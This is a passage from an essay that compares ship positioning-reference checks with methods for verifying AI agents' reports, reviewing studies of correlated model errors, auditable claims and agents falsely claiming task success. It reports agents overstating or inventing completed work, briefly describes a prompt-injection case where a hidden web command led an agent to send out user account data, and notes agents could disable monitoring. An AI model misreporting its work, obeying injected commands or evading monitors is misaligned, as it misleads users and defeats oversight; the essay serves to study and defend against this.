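Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities.

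Some inputs are harder than others, so programs may fail on the same ones even if their programmers never think alike. Difficulty is itself a shared cause, and a vote goes wrong whether the programs failed because of a hard input or a common misconception. Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless.

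For critical systems, more testing may not settle whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming so at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. If failures had been independent, about 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429.

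Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The task was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from most of the agents.

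Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting removes errors that only one program in a group makes, but not errors that two share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. No combination of models outperformed the best single model.

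Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that errors can share a cause even when they appear on different inputs. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most came from the same mistaken approach.

### How often language models are wrong together

Asking several models the same question gives a more direct measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

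Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

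Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. As with the acoustic systems in the North Sea, a list of names would not have revealed the dependence.

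Models increasingly serve as judges of other models' work, and panels of judges are meant to cancel out individual errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

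effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this only to about 2.6, because the formula approaches 1/φ as the number of judges grows. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time.

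Some of these items divide human readers too, so a model that departs from the majority view has not always made a clear mistake. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but this measure of difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) notes that the calculation of shared error goes wrong without any warning if the people who built the reference answers share the judges' biases.

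Mathematics problems have clearer answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave them to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those 17 problems.

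Checking sources in pairs can mislead in this way because how often two sources are wrong together doesn't determine how often a larger group is. Suppose three sources have four equally likely outcomes: only A is wrong, only B is wrong, only C is wrong, or all three are wrong. Each source is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected from independent errors.

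The evidence is weaker in some smaller tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some confident wrong answers, but in one comparison, with only 12 questions that both models got wrong, their agreement on wrong answers did not exceed chance by a statistically significant amount.

### One model checking another

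A model that checks another model's report acts as a second reference. The dangerous outcome is false agreement, in which both accept a false statement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express its rate as

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, both accept 1%, and the checker catches 90% of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%, and the checker catches only 58%.

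Choosing a checker from a different family of models did little to reduce false agreement in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They used 15 models from five families and read each model's judgement from its internal activity with a simple classifier. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the particular models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

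The formula helps explain this, because false agreement also depends on each model's accuracy. In the 10% example, lowering the correlation to 0.26 raises the share of mistakes that the checker catches from 58% to 67%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 5% of false statements raises that share to 71%. The gain from a more accurate checker may be smaller in practice, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors.

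Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two language models judging riddle answers shared about two-thirds of their errors, even though each agreed with human judges nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another.

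Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Like a ship's freeze test, this test can detect one kind of fault without needing a majority, but it can't detect other kinds.

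Checking one model against another is therefore useful mainly when they disagree. A disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, and a person can then investigate it or check it against another record. Agreement is much weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of models, and adding more models does little to strengthen it.

These experiments also gave every model the same correct question. A model that checks an agent's work usually reads the agent's log, and if only the harness writes that log, a wrong entry can mislead both models even if they were trained differently. In the flight booking example, a second model that reads "booking confirmed" in the log will probably agree that the flight is booked. Looking up the reservation in the airline's database would be a better check, but then the airline provides the independent evidence.

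Outside records need the same scrutiny. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers search for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail separately. For the flight, that would mean checking how each record gets its data. If the airline and the bank both learn of the purchase from the same booking website, a fault there could leave both records empty, or make both show a flight that nobody booked.

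## Making a report comparable with a measurement, and reading a mismatch

References that fail independently can still disagree when none of them is wrong, because they may measure different things. The second premise of the argument rules this out by assuming that the report and the references describe the same quantity, so that a mismatch means an error. This premise can fail even on a ship, where every position reference gives the controller a pair of coordinates.

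### Healthy references that disagree

In absolute referencing, a vessel holds position over a fixed point on the seabed, while in relative referencing it holds position relative to another structure, which may move. IMCA's *Important PRS considerations when operating close to an asset* (2023; PRS stands for position reference system) explains the distinction in response to several collisions near drilling vessels and other floating structures. The same instrument can be used for both. For example, a laser reflector gives an absolute position if it is on a platform that stands on the seabed, and a relative one if it is on a drillship.

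Suppose a supply vessel is lying still, 30 m west of a floating installation, when the installation swings 4 m east. The vessel's satellite receiver correctly shows no movement. Its laser and microwave radar, whose targets are on the installation, correctly show that the distance has grown to 34 m. If the crew entered those targets as fixed, the controller interprets the extra 4 m as the ship moving west. It now has readings of 0, −4 and −4 m, and a median test with a 3 m limit rejects the satellite receiver. The controller then drives the ship 4 m east, even though the ship had not drifted.

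With two satellite receivers and only the laser, the same test would reject the laser. The ship would then hold its position over the seabed even if the installation swung towards it. IMCA found that mixing absolute and relative references had contributed to the collisions, and it had already listed a drift-off with the same cause in 2018.

The readings become comparable once the controller allows for the movement of the target:

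ship's position over the seabed = target's position over the seabed + ship's position relative to the target

IMCA recommends entering the relative references as mobile, so that the controller no longer treats the target's movement as the ship's. The target's position then becomes a new unknown, and working it out uses up one of the measurements. With one satellite receiver and one laser, an error in the laser looks exactly like a movement of the installation, and telling them apart requires a second relative reference.

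A working reference also can't replace a lost one that measured something else. In IMCA's *Holding position, losing references* (2026), a vessel was approaching a floating production installation when a long swell made it roll up to 20 degrees. Its laser and radar kept losing their targets. Both satellite receivers worked throughout, but cargo work at close range depended on the distance to the installation. The crew moved away, tried again with the same result, and suspended the job until the sea improved.

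### From a sentence to a claim that a record can settle

An AI agent's report has no coordinates at all. The simplest way to compare it with a measurement is to reduce both to a yes or a no, as *MCAIR* (2026) does for completed tasks. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, a report is unfaithful if

completion according to the execution record < completion according to the report

If an agent finishes a task without claiming to have done so, the inequality reverses. The definition covers only the mismatch, not whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

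A report and a measurement are comparable only if they answer the same question. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent tried in two runs to deliver audio clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt each time. The agent admitted the failure in one run but told the user in the other that it had delivered the clips. In both runs it later obtained permission and delivered the clips elsewhere, so an automatic check of the final state gave both full reward. The check was right about the final state, but the agent's false statement was about an earlier moment.

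A correct record may also concern the wrong object. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 claims that agents conceded were false or unsupported after users challenged them. In 28 of these, the agent had credited real work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version. One agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), but the project had accepted that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Another agent reported that its new version was running and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. These cases resemble the ship beside the floating installation, where each reading was correct but the controller treated it as a measurement of something else.

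A much larger group, 235 of the 339 claims, overstated what the work had achieved. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, then assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The test result was correct, but it covered less than the agent claimed, and the plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

Different kinds of claims need to be checked against different records. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user-reported failures and found that 10.3% involved false accounts of the agent's own actions, 3.2% false accounts of its environment and 3.1% false accounts of its tools. A mail server's log may show whether an agent sent a message, but not whether it had a tool for reading calendars.

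Even "Your flight has been booked" is too vague to check properly. An airline may hold a seat for a day before anyone pays for it, and a bank may take another day to show the charge. A user who checks after ten minutes could find a reservation but no payment, even though nothing has gone wrong. A better claim would be that the airline had issued a ticket in the passenger's name for a particular flight by noon on 3 June.

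### Auditable claims

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a general form for such claims. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that applies, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
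- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The definition adapts a practice from auditing, where auditors accept a job only if suitable criteria exist and they can obtain evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition. Zhao and colleagues intended it for claims that organisations make about their agents, but the same four elements suit an agent's claims about itself.

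Their rule for judging a claim that every action met a policy has three possible verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the period in question. The claim is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records cover every action and that each action conformed. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

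### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues apply the rule to an invented case. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. That claim specifies no policy, period or record. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires a grant, a permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant has to name the recipient and identify the attachment by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway, which every external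 email has to pass through, each write a log that is relevant to the claim.

The case then goes through five states of the evidence:

1. The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. It shows what the agent could do and not what it did, so the March claim is undecidable.
2. For email tx-19, all three logs agree. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. This email met the policy, but the claim covers every such email in March.
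3. Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log contains no grant. If the server's log is complete, the verdict on the March claim is "contradicted".
4. Email tx-31 has no recorded grant either, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is "undecidable".
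5. The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the agent's log shows three. The log's digital signatures are valid, but they only authenticate the entries that are there. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is undecidable too.

One email was enough to contradict the claim, but to support it the auditor would have had to match every delivery in March with a grant. Tx-23 also shows that the finding depends on the wording of the policy. The user may well have wanted to send that email, and if the policy had accepted confirmations in the chat window, the same records could have supported the claim.

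### The five DP tests applied to reports

With a claim fixed, an operator can ask which of a DP controller's five tests would work on an agent's reports.

The counterpart of the freeze test checks whether an agent's reports vary across many tasks, and an agent that ends every task with "success" fails it. If an agent fails a tenth of its tasks and reports every result correctly, the chance of 50 "success" reports in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, agents that gave an explicit completion signal reported success in 75.8% of their failures.

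The sea always causes some variation on a ship, but an agent may never fail, so a very good agent given easy tasks would look frozen. An operator can avoid this by including some impossible tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, mention a similar experiment by another group, in which agents with broken tools or missing files hid the problem and reported success.

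For a variance test, the operator would ask the agent the same question about the same run several times. If it says it read 12 files, then 30, then 19, its answers vary too much to be useful. Repeating the task instead would not work, because the agent may really read a different number of files each time. Like the ship's version, this test would not catch a source that is consistently wrong.

The prediction test suits reports that contain numbers. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. The agent had added four, so the list should have had 10, and the user asked about the jump. A software agent has few limits comparable to a ship's mass on what it can do in a minute, so the operator often has to work out the expected value for each task.

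The divergence test would detect a steady bias, such as the coding agents' low predictions of their own token use. It also works on yes-or-no reports if the operator subtracts the recorded outcome from the reported one. Suppose an agent claims 12 successes that did not happen over 100 tasks and fails to claim 2 that did. The average difference is (12 − 2)/100 = +0.10, whereas equal numbers of errors in each direction would average zero. The ship's test compares readings with a prediction, but this version needs the true outcomes for at least a sample of tasks.

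The median test needs three separate sources for the same number. If an agent reports 3 searches, the search provider bills for 40 and the company's own network counts 41, the median is 40 and the agent's figure is far from it. For yes-or-no claims, the median is the majority's answer. The test doesn't work for free text, because sentences can't be ranked from low to high. The weighted average doesn't work for free text either, or even for yes-or-no claims, because there is no value halfway between a flight being booked and not being booked.

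Logs also allow reconciliation, in which an auditor compares two lists to find entries that appear in only one of them. The fourth email in March was found this way. A ship's position references don't allow this test because each gives only one reading at a time.

### Should the report have a vote?

A ship's controller tests each reference using evidence that includes the other references. An agent's report could likewise be both tested and used as evidence for testing other sources, or it could only be tested.

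The case for giving it a vote is that reports contain real information. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them, and none in the other 63%. An agent can also report things that no outside record contains, such as which of two conflicting instructions it followed. Its account can also be good evidence against it, as in the March case, where the agent's log helped establish that it had sent tx-23. Zhao and colleagues assume that an agent may leave actions out of such a log but never invents them. That assumption is plausible for actions that break a policy, but not for reports of success, where agents do claim actions that never happened.

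The flight booking example shows the problem with majority voting most clearly. The agent and the harness's log both report a booking, but the airline has no reservation. A majority vote would wrongly conclude that the flight is booked. Because the agent learned the result from the harness, the two reports come from one source, and their agreement is no more reliable than that of the two frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight.

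Weighing the votes would be fairer than counting them, but a claim of success may deserve very little weight. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, and checked the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that occurred only in that file. By this lenient test, 774 of the 1,140 runs still missed at least one file, and in 409 of those (53%) the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. Even if the agent also claimed one in all 366 runs that did cover every file, only 366 of the 775 claims were true. A claim would then raise the probability of a complete review from 32% to 47%, so it multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.53 ≈ 1.9. In the earlier calculation, an empty airline record multiplied the odds of a false report by 100.

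An admission of incomplete work is probably stronger evidence, because an agent has little obvious reason to admit a gap that isn't there. The study gives no rate of false admissions, since it put all complete runs in one category whatever their reports said. Agents disclosed the gap in 152 of the incomplete runs, but the rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5 disclosed it in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 3 of 78, so how much a reader can infer from a report that mentions no gap depends on the model.

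A DP crew can set a position reference to monitoring, which lets them watch its readings while the controller ignores it. IMCA describes doing this with the satellite receiver when a ship uses only relative references to keep its distance from a floating structure. An operator should treat an agent's claim of success the same way, comparing it with the records but not using it to decide whether the agent succeeded. An admission of failure, though, is reason enough to investigate. If no outside record exists, the verdict on a claim of success should usually be "undecidable", because the report is the only evidence.

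### Why most alarms may be false

A good check can produce mostly false alarms if false reports are rare. If an operator receives 10,000 reports, of which 1% are false, a check that catches 95% of the false reports but also flags 2% of the true ones would flag 95 false reports and 198 true ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
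| False reports | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True reports | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All reports | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The check is right about 98% of reports, yet only 95 of the 293 flagged reports (32%) are false. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator spends about half an hour for every false report found. A pass is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,707 passed reports (0.05%) are false.

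These error rates are close to those of FaithDetector, a tool built by Yang and colleagues in which a language model compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier records. Judged against human annotations, it caught 87% of unfaithful claims and flagged 2.2% of faithful ones. About a fifth of the claims in their test were unfaithful, so 91% of its alarms were right. If only 1% had been unfaithful, 28% of its alarms would have been right at the same error rates.

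It also matters whether the operator counts claims or reports. The reports in that test averaged nearly six claims each. If the detector's errors are independent, a completely faithful report with six claims has a 13% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

A second check on the flagged reports, with the same error rates and independent errors, would confirm 90 of the 95 true alarms and only 4 of the 198 false ones, so 96% of the remaining alarms would be right. The two checks together would miss 10 false reports, while the first alone would miss 5. If the checks shared a source of error, the improvement would be smaller.

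A DP controller gets new readings every second or so and can check whether a disagreement lasts, whereas an agent reports a booking only once. Checking the same record again later removes false alarms caused by a delay, but if the record is wrong, the second check will produce the same false alarm.

### Responding to a disagreement

DP crews decide before the work starts what they will do if something goes wrong. IMCA's *Guidance on operational activity planning* (2021) uses four alert levels, and its example for a vessel working with underwater robots covers position references. At green, all references work and the absolute and relative ones don't conflict. A deviation of more than 3 m brings an advisory alert, and work continues while the crew assesses the risk. If one reference is lost, the level is yellow and the crew prepares to suspend work. If more than one is lost, the level is red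 and work stops. In systems made by Kongsberg, the controller automatically requests a change of level when a value exceeds its limit. The operator can also raise or lower the level by hand, but automatic mode restricts lowering it.

IMCA's *Diving Operations from Vessels Operating in Dynamically Positioned Mode* (2008) sets stricter rules for divers. On a yellow alert, they stop work and move to an agreed safe place. If the DP operator can't give clear advice, the diving supervisor sends them back to the bell or basket that brought them down. On a red alert, they go back immediately. In each case, the divers move without waiting for anyone to work out which reference is wrong.

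After a yellow alert, IMCA wants the vessel to regain its redundancy, or the crew to assess all the risks fully, before work resumes. After a red alert, the crew must first investigate, fix the fault and test the system. In the example, the client must also agree to a restart, unless the alert was a yellow one that the crew called as a precaution. This exception gives the crew one less reason to delay raising an alarm.

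Crews don't always stop when they should. IMCA describes a vessel that was unloading cargo at a platform when low fuel pressure alarms began. The crew accepted and cleared them. Because only two lifts remained, they decided to finish the job first. The ship lost all power and drifted off with its last container hooked to the platform's crane. Those alarms were genuine, and an operator whose alarms are wrong two times out of three will be even more tempted to clear them.

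Asking an agent to rewrite its report until it matches the record would be a mistake, unless someone has found out which of them is wrong. According to IMCA, ship operators typically do something similar when a reference diverges. They reset it, which brings its reading back into line but may build the error into the controller's position. They should first move the ship away from the structure.

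With AI agents, the response to a mismatch often begins when a user happens to notice it. Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent conceded. Settling a case took 4.3 further messages from the user on average, and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. In one case the agent had reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong repository, and the user objected because the original pull request still showed conflicts. Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely rather than on suspicion, and taking the most care with claims that a decision depends on.

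An operator could also decide in advance how to respond to a mismatch, as ship operators do. The right-hand column of this table gives one possible set of rules, which nobody has tested.

| Level | On a ship | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Green | References agree, and work continues | Report matches the outside records, and the agent continues |
| Advisory | One reference deviates by more than 3 m, and the crew assesses the risk | One record disagrees about something easy to undo, and a person consults a second record |
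| Yellow | One reference is lost, and the crew prepares to suspend work | A record needed for the check is missing, or the disagreement concerns payments or outside messages, and the agent pauses |
| Red | More than one reference is lost, and work stops | Independent records show that a report about a serious action is false, and the operator withdraws the agent's access |

A missing record leads to a pause here, even though the verdict on the report would only be "undecidable". An auditor shouldn't accuse an agent of breaking a policy just because somebody lost a log, but an operator can pause the agent without accusing it of anything. Similarly, a DP crew prepares to stop after losing one reference because it may not notice the next fault.

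Pausing is usually easier for a software agent than for a ship, which has to keep holding its position with whatever still works. But a ship's references disagree while the work is going on, whereas an agent normally reports after it has acted, when the email has already gone. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the mail gateway check for a grant before delivering a message, which would have stopped tx-23.

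## Checking reports about actions

Most of an agent's actions change something outside the agent. A booking adds an entry to the airline's database, a script runs as a process on a computer, and an email passes through a mail server. An operator can compare the agent's report with any of these traces. But each trace covers only part of an action, so a report can match one and still be wrong.

### The final state

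The simplest way to check an agent's report is to look only at the result and see whether the file exists, the page has changed or the database contains the reservation. The checker doesn't need to know how the agent worked, and confident wording in the report makes no difference.

The timing of a check matters. In a stress test from *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent had to repair a database while an outside process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that succeeded just before the fault returned. The benchmark's own checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. Because a successful test can be out of date within a second, an operator should check a repair more than once.

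A correct final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the answer from the project's history. Similarly, a pass-or-fail check gives the same result for a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the code. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that 27% to 78% of the recorded successes on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check.

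The final state also doesn't show who produced it. If a colleague booked the flight yesterday, the reservation exists even if the agent did nothing today. Recording the state before the run as well as after it removes this error.

The check can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues list one benchmark that underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17% because its tolerances were too strict, and another that underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 16% because of a scoring bug. An operator who trusted those checks would have blamed the agents for failures that never happened.

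### Records from the operating system

Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A technology called eBPF lets administrators run small monitoring programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to follow an agent's process and every process that it starts. It also captures the text that the agent exchanges with its language model. It then links the model's instructions to events on the computer by checking which process started which, whether an event came within about half a second of a reply, and whether the same file name or command appears in both.

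In one test, an agent had to build a program from a public repository. The repository's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitoring tool recorded 521 events and combined them into 37, which ran from the visit to the web page to the transfer of the file. On three ordinary programming tasks, the monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

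Kernel records are detailed but reveal little about a process's purpose. Zheng and colleagues note that a process writing a harmless script looks the same as one writing malicious code, so their tool also records the model's text. Following child processes can also miss delayed effects, for example if an agent writes a script that a separate scheduler runs an hour later. *Agent-Warden* (2026) addresses this by tracking which process wrote a file and which process later read it.

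A record can confirm that an agent took an action without confirming that the action had the effect the agent claimed. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. A record of file changes would have confirmed the edit, but the user interface still requested 100 results at a time, so the edit had no effect there.

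These records are also external only if the agent cannot change them. An agent with administrator rights could switch off the monitoring or alter the monitoring files.

### Gateways and receipts

A mail gateway logs every email that passes through it, so if it has no record of an email, the agent did not send it that way. The agent may still have used another route, such as a webmail site in its browser. The gateway also records only what was sent, not what the recipient did with it.

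The company that runs the agent usually runs the gateway as well. This is no problem for a firm checking its own agent. But a customer who hires an agent from another company may need protection from that company too. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service receiving a request is a better witness, because it takes part in the event and doesn't belong to the agent's operator. The paper proposes a system of signed receipts, which works in four steps:

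1. The agent presents a signed permission token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token, handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions.
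4. The owner finds the receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. If an agent reports a booking but the airline, which normally issues receipts, hasn't issued one, the owner has good reason to doubt the report. The system can't reveal actions at services that issue no receipts, and a service could collude with the operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. In practice, most owners have to rely on records that recipients already keep, such as bank statements and order histories.

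The table applies these records to the flight booking.

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of the airline's database | The passenger has a reservation | Who made it, and whether the agent broke a spending rule on the way |
| Operating system | The agent's process connected to the booking site at 10:02 | Whether the airline accepted the booking |
| Gateway | The request and the reply, if the gateway can read them | Requests sent by another route |
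| The airline's record of requests | When the request arrived and what the airline did with it | What the agent did at other companies |

### Browser agents that never admitted failure

In September 2026 a researcher working alone posted an experiment with browser agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each made 20 attempts at each of four tasks. After every run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the researcher had set beforehand and never shown to the agent. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and the agents reported none of their failures.

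| Task | False reports of success, Mistral Small | False reports of success, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reaching a target number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Using controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Deleting elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Five other runs reached the step limit without a conclusion, and the remaining 64 succeeded. The agents therefore claimed success in all 155 runs they finished, and 59% of those claims were false. Because the agents made the same claim whatever happened, a reader can't use it to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, just as a ship's freeze test would reject a position reference that never varied.

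The agents could report failure, though. In a separate set of runs, the researcher deleted the browser's cookies halfway through the login task and reloaded the page. Mistral Small noticed that the login page had come back and reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. A reappearing login page is much easier to notice than a wrong number of elements.

A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, showed how an agent can misread good evidence. It often logged in correctly, recognised the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked it. In one such run, it finished by reporting that the "Login" link proved it had logged in. It failed this way in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10% to 60% across sessions. The failure did not occur in any of 26 runs after the researcher put three extra links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" out of first place, but the model had not become any better at recognising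 when to stop.

This is thin evidence for a general claim. The same person wrote the software, ran it and interpreted the results, and nobody has replicated them. That person found five measurement errors in the software during the work. The company hosting Llama-3.3-70B has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat that part under the same conditions.

Larger samples include many failures that agents handled honestly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. The agents claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted the problem or handed the customer over in 44%. The rest were unclear. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

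The rate of false claims also varied by setting, from 45% of failures in airline tasks to only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may explain the lower rate, but telecom was the only setting that allowed it, and it differed from the rest in other ways.

The harness can also freeze a report at one value. Two of the four agent designs in AppWorld, the set of tasks with everyday apps, wrote "success" to the database whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so they had to be left out of the analysis.

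Agents sometimes overlook failures that are evident from information they already have. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. A separate judge, using only the last camera images each agent had received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 81% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. Telling them when an individual movement had failed reduced the share of failed tasks that ended in a claim of success only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still put the object in the wrong place.

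### Asking another model to read the log

If agents miss their own failures, another model might find them by reading the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. If staff could review only a tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes by using the classifier to choose which runs to review, compared with 13% by using the best judge.

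The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had to give one verdict on a whole run. Yang and colleagues got better results on coding reports with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them. FaithDetector, which runs on the same model but checks claims one by one, caught 87%. The two papers used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that checking claims individually helps.

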